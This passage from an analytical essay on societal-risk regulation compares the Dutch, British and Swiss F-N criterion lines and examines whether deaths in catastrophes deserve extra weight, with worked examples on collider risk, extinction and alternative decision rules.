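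The old line is still used in some places. For example, the province of Zuid-Holland's ordinance still applies a group-risk test to developments that could raise the risk above the orientation value (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2024).

### The British and Swiss limits

The British criterion started as a single point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, treats the risk as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people happen more than once in 5,000 years. One point doesn't determine a line, so HSE had to assume a slope, and it used −1 in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors of major-hazard sites. Since 50/5,000 is 0.01, the permitted frequency of accidents that kill n or more people is 0.01/n per year.

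| Deaths, at least | Dutch line | British line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 | once in 10 million years | once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 | once in a billion years | once in 100,000 years |

The hypothetical plant's toxic cloud is more than twice as frequent as the Dutch line permits, but it could be almost 700 times as frequent as it is without crossing the British line. The gap comes from differences in the lines' slopes, values of C and purposes. Risks above HSE's line are intolerable, and operators below it must still by law reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

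HSE said in the circular that Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal risk. Its policy was not to force operators to reduce purely societal risk, but it wanted them to take cheap measures voluntarily. HSE has since withdrawn the circular. The 2001 publication remains guidance, and the risk consultants Burnup and Smith report that industry widely uses it to decide which risks are tolerable.

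The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über den Schutz vor Störfällen* (1991), the Swiss ordinance on major accidents, requires an accident to be less likely the greater the harm it could do, but it does not specify a slope. Any falling line would satisfy it, even one with slope −0.5, which would let larger accidents contribute more expected deaths than smaller ones. The guidance by Hösli and colleagues draws the line on a diagram but does not give a formula for it.

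The Swiss diagram treats ten or more deaths as severe harm and divides severe accidents into three zones. If any part of a plant's curve enters the unacceptable zone, the authority orders a reduction in risk, and Jung and colleagues add that it cannot grant a permit. In the transition zone, the authority weighs the need for protection against private and public interests in the plant. If the whole curve lies in the acceptable zone, the assessment ends, but the owner must still take every measure that is technically available and affordable.

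An authority that follows the guidance may assume it is complying with federal law, but authorities can also choose another lawful method. According to a legal commentary from Omnilex, the guidance carries great weight in practice. The Federal Office for the Environment (BAFU), which published the guidance, wrote in *Berücksichtigung von Erdbeben in der Störfallvorsorge* (2025) that the criteria had worked well.

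The Swiss scale ends at about 2,150 deaths. Hösli and colleagues consider assessing larger accidents partly political and leave it to broad working groups. In such a process for chlorine transport by rail, the parties agreed on stricter criteria than for other dangerous goods because a tanker accident could kill so many people. An authority may also set an absolute limit on harm, whatever its probability, but only in the range of real catastrophes.

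### Why the slope acts as an exponent

All accidents on Farmer's original line, which had a slope of −1.5, had the same weighted risk at k = 1.5. Likewise, all single-accident hazards on a line with a slope of −2 have the same weighted risk at k = 2.

But most hazards can cause accidents of many sizes. Suppose F follows a power law, where F1 is the frequency of accidents with at least one death and a is the tail index:

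F(n) = F1 × n^(−a)

The frequency of accidents with between n and n + dn deaths is then a × F1 × n^(−a−1) dn. To find the weighted risk from one tenfold band of sizes, from m deaths to 10m, multiply by n^k and integrate:

weighted risk in the band = a × F1 × ∫ n^(k−a−1) dn

If k = a, the integral is ln 10 for every m, so each band contributes the same amount, about 2.3 × a × F1. Otherwise, each band contributes 10^(k−a) times as much as the band below it. The table applies this to a hazard whose curve follows the Dutch line exactly, with F1 = 0.001 and a = 2.

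| Deaths | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.0018 | 0.0046 | 0.018 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.00018 | 0.0046 | 0.18 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.000018 | 0.0046 | 1.8 |

The smallest accidents account for 90% of the total at k = 1, and the largest account for 90% at k = 3. The three bands contribute equally only at k = 2. A limit with slope −2 therefore behaves like an exponent of 2, in the sense that both trade frequency against size at the same rate.

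### What the slopes imply in money

The consulting engineer Niels Peter Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, used this equivalence to put a price on each slope. He started from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing a single death and calculated the value of each death in larger accidents, in millions of francs:

| Deaths in the accident | Slope −1 | Slope −2 | Slope −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
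| 10 | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | 70,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 | 7,000,000 |

At slope −2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. At slope −3 it counts as 7,000 trillion, whereas Høj puts the world's yearly output at less than 100 trillion. Under the ACRS exponent of 1.2, the accident would count as about 28 billion francs, or 28 million per death.

Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of a large accident directly rather than representing them with extra weight, since he thinks a slope models them badly. An enforced limit costs money, because the operator of a plant just above the line has to pay for the reduction or close. A regulator might still object that one can refuse to tolerate an accident without being willing to pay 7 billion francs per death to prevent it. Høj's table shows how high the cost could go if the regulator did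 value accidents as the slope implies.

### Judging a hazard by its worst point

The best-known criticism of criterion lines comes from Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They objected that the lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument by giving each hazard a score v:

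v = the largest value, over all n, of F(n) / permitted F(n)

A hazard is tolerable if v is at most 1. Someone who uses the line to choose between hazards picks the one with the lowest v. This is a minimax rule, because v is itself a maximum.

On the Dutch line, the ratios for the hypothetical plant are 0.47 at 3 deaths, 0.84 at 20 and 2.25 at 150, so v is 2.25. If the operator prevented all fires at the loading bay, the plant's expected deaths would fall by 73%, but v would still be 2.25.

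A line can also reject the safer of two sites. Consider two invented sites and the British line:

| Site | Accidents per million years | v | Expected deaths per year | Weighted risk at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 125 with 100 deaths | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| Refinery | 9,000 with 1 death, 900 with 10, 90 with 100, 10 with 1,000 | 1 | 0.037 | 11 |

The depot fails and the refinery passes, although the refinery has about three times the expected deaths. The refinery passes because the line allows the maximum risk at every accident size, and the test never adds up the risk across sizes. Aversion to catastrophe does not explain the result, since the refinery is worse at every exponent and nearly nine times worse at k = 2.

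Høj shows how much expected deaths can differ between hazards that are both just acceptable under the same line. A hazard with one possible accident can have at most 0.01 expected deaths per year, while one whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000 has 0.075. HSE appears to have made the same calculation when it converted its line into a total of 75,000, which matches the 0.075 if the unit is deaths per million years.

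HSE also used a lower boundary, below which risks were broadly acceptable. It assumed that this boundary was 100 times lower than the upper one, which would make the total 750, a hundredth of 75,000, but it gave 520. The total would be 520 if the line stopped at 100 deaths instead of 1,000. As with the later British version of Farmer's line, the total at a slope of −1 depends heavily on where the line stops.

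#### When hazards share a site

When the line is used to compare two designs, an unrelated third hazard can also reverse which one is better. Suppose a company is choosing between Design A, which would have 800 accidents per million years with 10 deaths each, and Design B, which would have 90 accidents per million years with 100 deaths each. On the British line, v is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so A is better.

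Suppose the site already has a storage tank that causes 300 accidents per million years, with 10 deaths each. With Design A, the site would have 1,100 accidents with at least 10 deaths per million years, above the line's limit of 1,000, so it would fail with a v of 1.1. With Design B, v would still be 0.9 and the site would pass. The tank adds 0.003 expected deaths per year with either design, and A is still better at both k = 1 and k = 2, but B now does better against the line.

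Evans and Høj test the objection that a larger site should have a higher limit. They use two systems and a line that permits accidents with n or more deaths 1/n times a year. One system kills 10 people once in ten years, and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years, so each has a v of exactly 1. If both are only just tolerable, the pair should also be only just tolerable when the limit is doubled to 2/n, with a v of 1. But the pair has accidents with 10 or more deaths 0.11 times a year, and the doubled limit permits 0.2, so v falls to 0.55. If the limit stays at 1/n, v rises to 1.1.

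This matters in practice because regulators have to define the unit they are judging. The Dutch line applies to each facility, and the Swiss guidance applies to each plant and each 100 metres of transport route. If a company can get separate permits for two halves of a site, each half is allowed the full frequency limit.

### A limit on the sum

Evans and Verlander's alternative is to compare expected disutility with a threshold. In the notation used here, with n^k as the disutility function, the rule is:

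sum of frequency × n^k ≤ threshold

The left side is the weighted risk R, with frequencies in place of probabilities. Because R is a sum, the storage tank adds the same amount to both designs and cannot reverse their order. If two systems are each exactly at their thresholds, their combined risk equals the sum of the thresholds. The ACRS limit on equivalent early deaths already had this form.

The rule needs an estimate of how likely an accident is to kill each possible number of people. Evans and Verlander estimate this from the share of accidents with each death toll. Rheinberger and Treich cite Bedford's objection that this approximation is mistaken for rare events with many deaths. An exponent above 1 gives the most weight to these events, so the objection is more serious at k = 2 than at k = 1.

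HSE moved to a sum of this kind. In its circular, HSE told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths, which amounts to setting k = 1, because recent research had cast doubt on building aversion to large accidents explicitly into the mathematics.

Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, an article from a safety consultancy, recommends criterion lines because they show clearly how the frequency of accidents relates to their size. It also notes that a steep slope favours designs with less potential for mass deaths. An engineer who sees the hypothetical plant's curve above the Dutch line at 150 deaths knows which accident to work on and how much to reduce it. A single total would hide this, and would mix good data on small fires with guesses about toxic clouds.

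The experience of the three countries only partly supports this defence. Swiss authorities do use their line to decide whether a plant may operate. The Dutch government replaced the curve partly because officials and citizens found it hard to relate to, which counts against recommending it for its clarity. HSE chose not to enforce its criterion for purely societal risks.

Some regulators first discard the options that fail a limit, then apply cost-benefit analysis to the rest, as Rheinberger and Treich describe. If the depot and the refinery were competing proposals, this procedure would eliminate the depot before anyone compared their total harm.

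### Weighted deaths in cost-benefit analysis

Hans Bohnenblust and Paul Slovic used weighted deaths within cost-benefit analysis, as the ACRS cost test did. At Høj's 7 million francs for a single death, preventing the depot's accident would be worth 87,500 francs a year at k = 1, about 220,000 at k = 1.2, and 8.75 million at k = 2. The British line, if enforced, would require the depot to reduce its accidents from 125 to 100 per million years, whatever the cost, but no further.

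British regulation can give large accidents extra weight without using an exponent. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* explains that this judgement should take into account whether many people could be killed at once. HSE's circular mentions a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. If a regulator applied a factor of 10 to an accident with 1,000 deaths, each death would receive the same weight as in the power-law formula with k = 1.33.

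Swiss officials considered a similar weighting when they designed a cost-benefit test for water pollution from existing railways, roads and oil pipelines. Hösli and colleagues give as reasons for it that society wants to avoid very large harms and that estimates for rare events are uncertain. Consultants ran the pilot calculations with and without the extra weight and found it had little effect on which safety measures they would choose. The formula in the guidance for polluted surface water multiplies the frequency of each accident by the polluted area and the cost per unit of area, so its exponent is 1.

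## Arguments for counting a death in a catastrophe as more than one

Swiss officials considered giving large accidents extra weight for two reasons, one about how bad an accident would be and the other about how likely it is. Expected harm is probability times harm, so an analyst who finds a mistake in either estimate can correct that estimate directly. The analyst needs an exponent only if the corrected expected harm still leaves something out.

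### Damage beyond the deaths

Some people argue that k should be above 1 because a large accident can also destroy the institutions a community depends on. A town that loses a third of its people may lose its hospital, employers and council too, while a town that loses ten people still has them. If this further damage grows faster than the number of deaths, so does the total harm. Griesmeyer and Okrent, who worried that society might not recover from a catastrophe, also wanted more research on the cost of contaminating a large aquifer, fertile farmland or residential areas.

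These premises are plausible, but they are reasons to count the damage. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 200 badly injured people at once, and that 10% of the injured die with treatment and 50% die without it.

| Injured in one accident | Deaths | Deaths per 100 injured |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 | 120 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 420 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 4,920 | 49 |

One accident with 1,000 injured kills 420 people, while ten accidents with 100 injured each kill 100 in total, so at k = 1 the single accident is 4.2 times as bad. An analyst who raises k to 1.2 because large accidents overwhelm hospitals makes it 8.9 times as bad, but counts the overcrowding twice, once in the death toll and once in the exponent.

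The power law also has the wrong shape here. Deaths double when the number of injured rises from 100 to 200, increase sixfold from 200 to 400, and roughly double from 5,000 to 10,000. The jump comes just above 200 because the hospitals can take 200 patients, and it would come at a different number in a region with different hospital capacity.

Damage other than deaths also needs its own estimate. An exponent on deaths adds weight to an airliner crash at sea that kills 300 people and contaminates no land, but it adds none to the loss of homes around Fukushima. Some indirect effects are reasons to give catastrophes less weight. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, mentions Zeckhauser's suggestion that people might pay less in total to prevent a catastrophe, since there is less grief when whole families and communities die together.

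An exponent could still be a useful shortcut. If researchers measured the total harm of many chemical accidents and found that it grew roughly as n^1.2, an analyst with only a death toll could use k = 1.2 to estimate the total harm. That exponent would be an empirical finding about chemical accidents, and the analyst would have to return to k = 1 once a direct estimate of the damage was available.

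### Accidents as warnings

An accident can also change what people believe about a technology. If larger accidents cause more alarm, and alarm is harmful, that seems to be another reason to give them extra weight. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff agreed that accidents signal future trouble, but argued from a number of empirical studies that there was not enough justification for using any function of the number of deaths to model an accident's effect on society.

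Griesmeyer and Okrent mention that the Three Mile Island accident might be expected to cause one extra cancer death. An accident that kills one person has a weight of 1 at every exponent, yet Three Mile Island set off the American work on numerical safety goals. Griesmeyer and Okrent even suggest that safety criteria should perhaps deal with accidents of this kind, which do little radiological harm outside the plant. By contrast, people learn little about coaches when one skids on ice and kills 40 people.

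People learn from an accident mostly how likely such accidents are. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a new type of reactor has one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and a 10% chance that the rate is ten times higher. Their average estimate is 1.9 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Then a serious accident happens in the first reactor-year. This was ten times as likely under the higher rate, so by Bayes' rule the chance of the higher rate rises from 10% to about 53%, and the average estimate triples to 5.7. The number of deaths doesn't enter the calculation, so the engineers would learn the same amount about the reactor whether the wind blew the release out to sea or over a city.

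News of an accident at one reactor gives the operators of other reactors a chance to fix them, and does not make those reactors more dangerous. The harm from such a signal comes from how people respond to it. *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk* (Jackson and Kunreuther, 1981) describes two opposite errors. Many members of the public treat an accident as impossible until one happens, then overestimate the chance of another. Experts tend to repair whatever caused the particular failure and keep assuming that their designs have eliminated the danger. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the NRC ordered better fire protection but rejected the argument that the fire had shown a reactor core could overheat.

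Public alarm can close nuclear plants, delay new ones and make electricity more expensive. In 1980 the industry's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center estimated that delays, cancellations and reactors never ordered would add nearly a trillion dollars to American fuel bills by the end of the century. The center had an interest in producing a high figure, and it did not attribute the whole sum to accidents. But if an analyst expects an accident to lead to such costs, they are part of the accident's harm whether it kills nobody or 1,000 people.

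### The loss of everyone

A society can rebuild after most disasters, but not after extinction. Since only very large catastrophes threaten such a permanent loss, someone might conclude that each death in them should count for more. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the larger difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild a civilisation with a long history ahead of it.

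No reasonable exponent can represent Parfit's view. If killing everyone has a weight of 1, killing 99% has a weight of 0.99^k. The table shows how the total is divided between his two steps.

| k | From peace to 99% killed | From 99% to 100% killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |

The second step is as large as the first only when 0.99^k equals one half, which requires k to be about 69. At k = 69, an accident with 20 deaths would be about 590 billion billion times as bad as one with 10. To make the second step 1,000 times as large as the first, k would have to be about 687.

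The simpler way to represent the view is to add the lost future to the harm of extinction. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made what he called a crude calculation of its size. He assumed that humanity could last for the billion years the Earth has left, with about 10 billion people alive at a time, each living 100 years:

10^10 people × 10^9 years / 10^2 years per life = 10^17 lives

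That is ten million times the number of people who would die in the catastrophe itself. If the harm includes this figure, the step from 99% to 100% is enormous at k = 1, and every smaller accident keeps its ordinary weight.

An exponent of 1.7 would also count each death as ten million deaths if 10 billion people died, because (10^10)^0.7 is 10^7. But it would give a war that killed 99% of people about 98% of the weight of extinction. It would also count each death in an accident that killed 1,000 people as 126 deaths, even though such an accident wouldn't threaten humanity's future.

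The jump in harm could come before the last death. If the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people had a one in ten chance of never recovering, and Kent's figure were right, the expected loss would be 10^16 future lives, a tenth of the loss from extinction. How the harm rises between a billion deaths and eight billion then depends on the chances of recovery, which can't be calculated from the ratio of two death tolls.

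The argument persuades only people who give weight to future lives. Kent accepts that his calculation will not convince those who doubt that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. He did not think the question had been debated widely enough to show which view most people would take. He also concedes that it is difficult to say who is harmed, since people who never exist cannot miss their lives. Readers who give no weight to future lives could still regret the loss of other species or of the record of human culture, and could again add that loss as a specific harm.

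### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Insurers can rely on expected values because they cover thousands of houses, so the average loss per house will be close to the expected loss. Humanity cannot average its losses over many extinctions. If repetition is the only justification for expected values, they are no guide to a global catastrophe, and a more cautious rule might be better.

The premise about repetition is the weak one. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations of expected-utility theory by proving that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The proof does not use long-run averages, so it covers a gamble that happens only once.

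However, the theorem does not support k = 1 either, because it leaves the utility function open. A person can satisfy the axioms while minimising the expected value of n, n^1.2 or n². Not everyone accepts the axioms, either. Linnerooth-Buyer cites a review by Paul Schoemaker which found that many people keep violating them after being told they are doing so, and some theorists have built rules that reweight the probabilities instead.

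Doubts about using expected values for a single trial can also lead to less caution. Someone could reason that a one-in-50-million catastrophe will almost certainly not happen, and ignore it. Physicists came close to this in a dispute about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York.

#### Kent and the collider

Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also had evidence, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived them for 4.5 billion years. Dar and colleagues calculated from the observed rate of exploding stars that the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run was below 2 in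 100 million, a limit they called safe and stringent.

Kent multiplied the limit, 2 in 100 million, by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. If so, the limit was not enough reassurance by itself. The most cautious limit from a second group, Busza and colleagues, was one in 100,000, which allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true probability might well be zero. He asked whether the limits alone justified going ahead, as both groups had at first suggested. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on the subject at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the number of people on Earth.

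Kent's argument depends on expected values, though it is sometimes read as a case against them. He treats 120 deaths as a lower bound on the harm from the risk, and adds that risk aversion can only raise the figure. For several exponents, the table gives the size of a single accident that, if it were certain to happen, would be as bad as the risk.

| k | Certain deaths as bad as a 2-in-100-million chance of 6 billion deaths |
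|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 120 |
| 1.2 | about 2,300 |
| 2 | about 850,000 |

So 120 is a minimum only if k is at least 1. Kent supports that assumption with the principle that rational people are risk averse, using insurance and investment as examples. But these are choices about money, and a dislike of losing income does not show that a death counts for more when others die too. His conclusion already holds at k = 1, however, so it does not need a higher exponent.

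Kent's stricter limits also come from counting harm, without an exponent. British rules for nuclear waste allowed a risk of about one in a million per year to a small group, which Kent took to be about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths with 6 billion people at risk gives a limit of roughly 10^(−15) per year. Including the 10^17 future lives lowers it to 10^(−22). Kent grants that one could weigh the benefits of the research, including a small chance of discoveries that save many lives, against the risk. He replies that this would justify the risk but wouldn't make it negligible.

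### Doubt about small probabilities

Nobody can check an estimate of one in a million against experience. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no such probability in the scientists' analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

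Griesmeyer and Okrent cite research showing that experts are prone to underestimate risks. If they are, and if they underestimate the risks of large, rare accidents most, an exponent might seem a sensible safeguard.

It would be better to correct the probability. Let p₁ be the probability if the analysis is sound, p₂ the probability if it contains a serious mistake, and q the chance of such a mistake. Then:

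p = (1 − q) × p₁ + q × p₂

Suppose p₁ is one in a billion, p₂ is one in 10,000 and q is one in 1,000. The result is about one in 10 million, 100 times the analyst's original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction would be the same for an accident with 10 deaths as for one with 10,000. An exponent of 1.2 would multiply the weight given to the first accident by 1.6 and the second by 6.3, even if decades of records had settled the probabilities of both accidents.

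Uncertainty about an accident's probability does not by itself justify extra weight if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the probability is equally likely to be one or three in a million, the weighted risk is the same as if it were known to be two in a million. This holds for every k because the weighted risk is proportional to the probability p.

When the exponent k is above 1, doubt about how dangerous something is can count against it, even if the expected number of deaths is unchanged. Linnerooth-Buyer repeats an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser in which doctors can treat 1,000 patients with either of two chemicals. The first gives each patient a one-in-1,000 risk of cancer. The second is probably harmless, but has a 10% chance of giving every patient a one-in-100 risk. If each cancer is fatal, both have one expected death. But if the second chemical is dangerous,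 it is dangerous for everyone, so its deaths are more likely to occur together. Squaring the total number of deaths gives an average of about 2 for the first chemical and 11 for the second. This gives someone who already accepts k = 2 a reason to avoid the second, less familiar chemical, but gives someone who uses k = 1 no reason to change the exponent.

#### Bowen's remedy

Bowen dealt with the doubt more directly, by demanding about 99% confidence that a potentially catastrophic plant met the usual limit of one in 100,000 per year. If engineers understand the process well and are 99% sure that the true risk is no more than three times their best estimate, the plant passes with a best estimate of one in 300,000. If they can only be 99% sure that the true risk is no more than 100 times their best estimate, the plant needs a best estimate of one in 10 million.

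An exponent would treat the two plants alike if their accidents were equally large. Under Bowen's rule, the second operator can gain by learning more about the process, even if the plant becomes no safer. Okrent and Whipple wanted their 90% confidence level to give the same incentive for better data. They kept it separate from their penalty for large accidents so that an operator could see how much of the burden came from ignorance and how much from the size of the possible disaster.

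It is hard to show with 99% confidence that a kind of plant meets an accident limit. If it has λ accidents per plant-year, the chance of none in T plant-years is e^(−λT), which falls to 1% when λ × T is 4.6. For a limit of one accident in 100,000 plant-years, the operators would need 460,000 plant-years without an accident. No industry has a record that long, so the confidence must come from models of the plant, which may be wrong.

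Neither approach helps with an accident that the analysis leaves out. Jackson and Kunreuther report that once the NRC had approved a reactor's emergency cooling system, it excluded core overheating from the accidents it considered credible. Excluding an accident sets its p to zero, so its weighted risk is zero at any exponent. They say the NRC therefore never compared how different reactor designs would behave if the core did overheat.

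A court case over nuclear shipments through New York City depended on a similar gap. A 1980 study estimated that the worst credible accident would kill about 5 people early and 1,800 later through cancer, and that its probability was around one in a million. That is about 0.0018 expected deaths, or a weighted risk of 0.008 if k = 1.2 applies to both early and later deaths. The study left out sabotage, which another report crudely estimated could cause as many as a million fatal cancers. If such an attack also had a probability of one in a million, the expected deaths would rise to about 1, a far bigger change than the exponent makes.

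The trial judge sided with the city, which wanted to keep its ban on the shipments. He held that some consequences are so grave that their "mere credibility" makes them significant, however unlikely. His standard is more extreme than the weighted formula with any exponent, because under the formula a catastrophe still counts for less as it becomes less likely. An appeals court reversed him.

### The economists' case for an exponent of 1

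Once an analyst has counted the indirect damage, the lost future and the harm from public reactions, and corrected the probabilities, a general exponent above 1 can be justified only by the value judgment that 1,000 deaths together are worse than 1,000 deaths apart, even when everything else about them is the same. The arguments from damage, warnings, extinction and doubt do not support that judgment, since they are reasons to improve the estimates of harm or probability. Expected-utility theory is consistent with the judgment but gives no reason to accept it.

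Many economists reject this weighting because it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would remove a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that an industrial accident kills 1,000 people. The second would rebuild a road junction where 0.3 people die in an average year. Rebuilding the junction would prevent three times as many expected deaths. At k = 1.2, however, the industrial accident has a weight of 0.4 per year against 0.3 for the junction, so the government would choose the first programme. If it made the same choice in 1,000 such cases, then in an average decade it would prevent one accident with 1,000 deaths but fail to prevent 3,000 road deaths.

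Linnerooth-Buyer reports that Zeckhauser and Viscusi called the way society manages risk deeply flawed and wanted policy to focus on the number of lives saved. In the same account, Lichtenstein and colleagues were more persuaded that public decision makers have a moral duty to save as many lives as they can, which implies k = 1.

She disputes that economics supports this conclusion. Cost-benefit analysis values a safety measure by what people would pay for it. If 1,000 people each face a one-in-1,000 risk of death, they will pay the same to remove it whether they would die separately or together, but only if they care about nothing except their chance of survival and nobody else is willing to pay to protect them. In practice people also care how they die, and their relatives care too. She adds that nearly all public spending could have saved lives somewhere else. A government whose only test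 was the duty to save lives could never pay for anything that does not lengthen life.

This weakens the claim that cost-benefit analysis requires k = 1, but it does not establish a higher exponent. Linnerooth-Buyer separates an aversion to many deaths at once from an aversion to fates that people share and cannot control. She finds the second easier to defend, because it does not imply that a life is worth more when others are lost with it. However, the formula n^k cannot express this second aversion. Someone who would pay extra to avoid a danger outside their control has the same reason to pay when it threatens only them, but n^k gives an accident with one death a weight of 1 at every exponent.

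## Other ways of giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The power formula changes how bad each death toll is counted as being, but not the probabilities. Expected-utility theory allows any such scale of badness, so the formula is consistent with it even though it doesn't rank risks by expected deaths. Some other rules count every death equally and instead change the weight given to the probabilities.

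Expected-utility theory rests on the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states it for lotteries. Suppose B is at least as good as A. Then a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and otherwise C, whatever C is. Weighted risk obeys the axiom at every exponent, because:

R(A with probability p, otherwise C) = p × R(A) + (1 − p) × R(C)

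The term for C is the same when B takes the place of A, so it cannot change which lottery is better.

The theory also needs a continuity axiom, which implies that for any outcome, however bad, there is some chance of it small enough to accept. Many people who say that no chance of death is worth $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. The power formula also satisfies this axiom, since n^k is finite even when n is the whole population. The New York judge came close to rejecting continuity in holding that the "mere credibility" of a grave enough disaster makes it significant.

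### One choice under four rules

Suppose a safety agency must choose between a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and 10 certain deaths. Both options have 10 expected deaths. With an exponent of k = 2, the power formula gives the gamble a weight of 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000 and the certain deaths a weight of 10² = 100.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility, in 2013. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its formula. The agency starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that come only with luck count for less than their probability. The worst outcome of the gamble is 1,000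 deaths, and there is a 99% chance of improving on it by 1,000 lives:

−1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −19.9

The 10 certain deaths score −10, so the gamble is about twice as bad.

The Dutch committee on flood defences scored a risk by adding three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has a standard deviation of 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5, so it scores 10 + 3 × 99.5, or about 308. Ten certain deaths have a standard deviation of zero, so they score 10. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed a related rule in 1953, which adjusts expected utility for the standard deviation and for how lopsided the gamble is.

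The agency could also look only at the average harm in the worst 1% of cases. For the gamble this is 1,000 deaths, and for the certain deaths it is 10.

Under all four rules, 10 certain deaths are preferable to the accident, but the rules' scores diverge as the accident becomes larger and rarer. The table keeps expected deaths at 10 and gives each risk's score as a multiple of the score for 10 certain deaths.

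| Risk | Power, k = 1.2 | Power, k = 2 | Buchak, r(p) = p² | Mean plus three standard deviations | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | 2.5 | 100 | 1.99 | 31 | 100 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths | 16 | 1 million | 2.00 | about 3,000 | 100 |
| One-in-800-million chance of 8 billion deaths | 60 | 800 million | 2.00 | about 85,000 | 100 |

Buchak's rule can at most double the weight of the worst case, because with this r it gives a worst case of probability p the weight 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². A more extreme risk function could remove this limit. For example, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) gives the worst case a weight of √p, so a one-in-a-million disaster gets 1,000 times the weight it has in expected value. With either function, the extra weight depends on how rare the disaster is, not on how many people it kills.

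If the chance of a disaster stays at 1% and its death toll rises from 1,000 to 8 billion, expected deaths rise by a factor of 8 million. The scores under Buchak's rule, the standard-deviation rule and the tail average rise by the same factor, but the score under the power formula with k = 2 rises by a factor of 64 trillion. An agency's choice between these rules therefore matters most for extinction, where the death toll is as large as it can be.

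The rule with standard deviations ranks single rare accidents almost exactly as the power formula does at k = 2, which is why it produced the slope of −2 in the Dutch line. But it can also give a hazard a worse score because it might kill nobody. A hazard that is certain to kill 100 people scores 100, while one with a 90% chance of killing 100 people and a 10% chance of killing nobody scores 90 + 3 × 30 = 180, even though it can never kill more than 100.

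The tail average is flawed in a different way, because it ignores everything outside the tail. If the gamble also killed 10 people whenever the large accident did not happen, its score would still be 1,000. Rheinberger and Treich point out that someone averse to catastrophe also cares how likely the second-worst and third-worst outcomes are.

Some people who call themselves risk averse would give remote catastrophes less weight. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish wanting to avoid the worst from disregarding very small probabilities. An agency that disregarded very small probabilities might ignore the last two risks in the table.

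### The Allais choices

The best-known argument for leaving expected utility comes from Allais, who asked people to make two choices about money:

- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money produces both preferences. The same structure can be built with deaths. Suppose an epidemic threatens 2,000 people, and the number who die depends on the plan and on how the disease behaves:

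| Plan | Deaths in the 1% case | Deaths in the 10% case | Deaths in the 89% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| D | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

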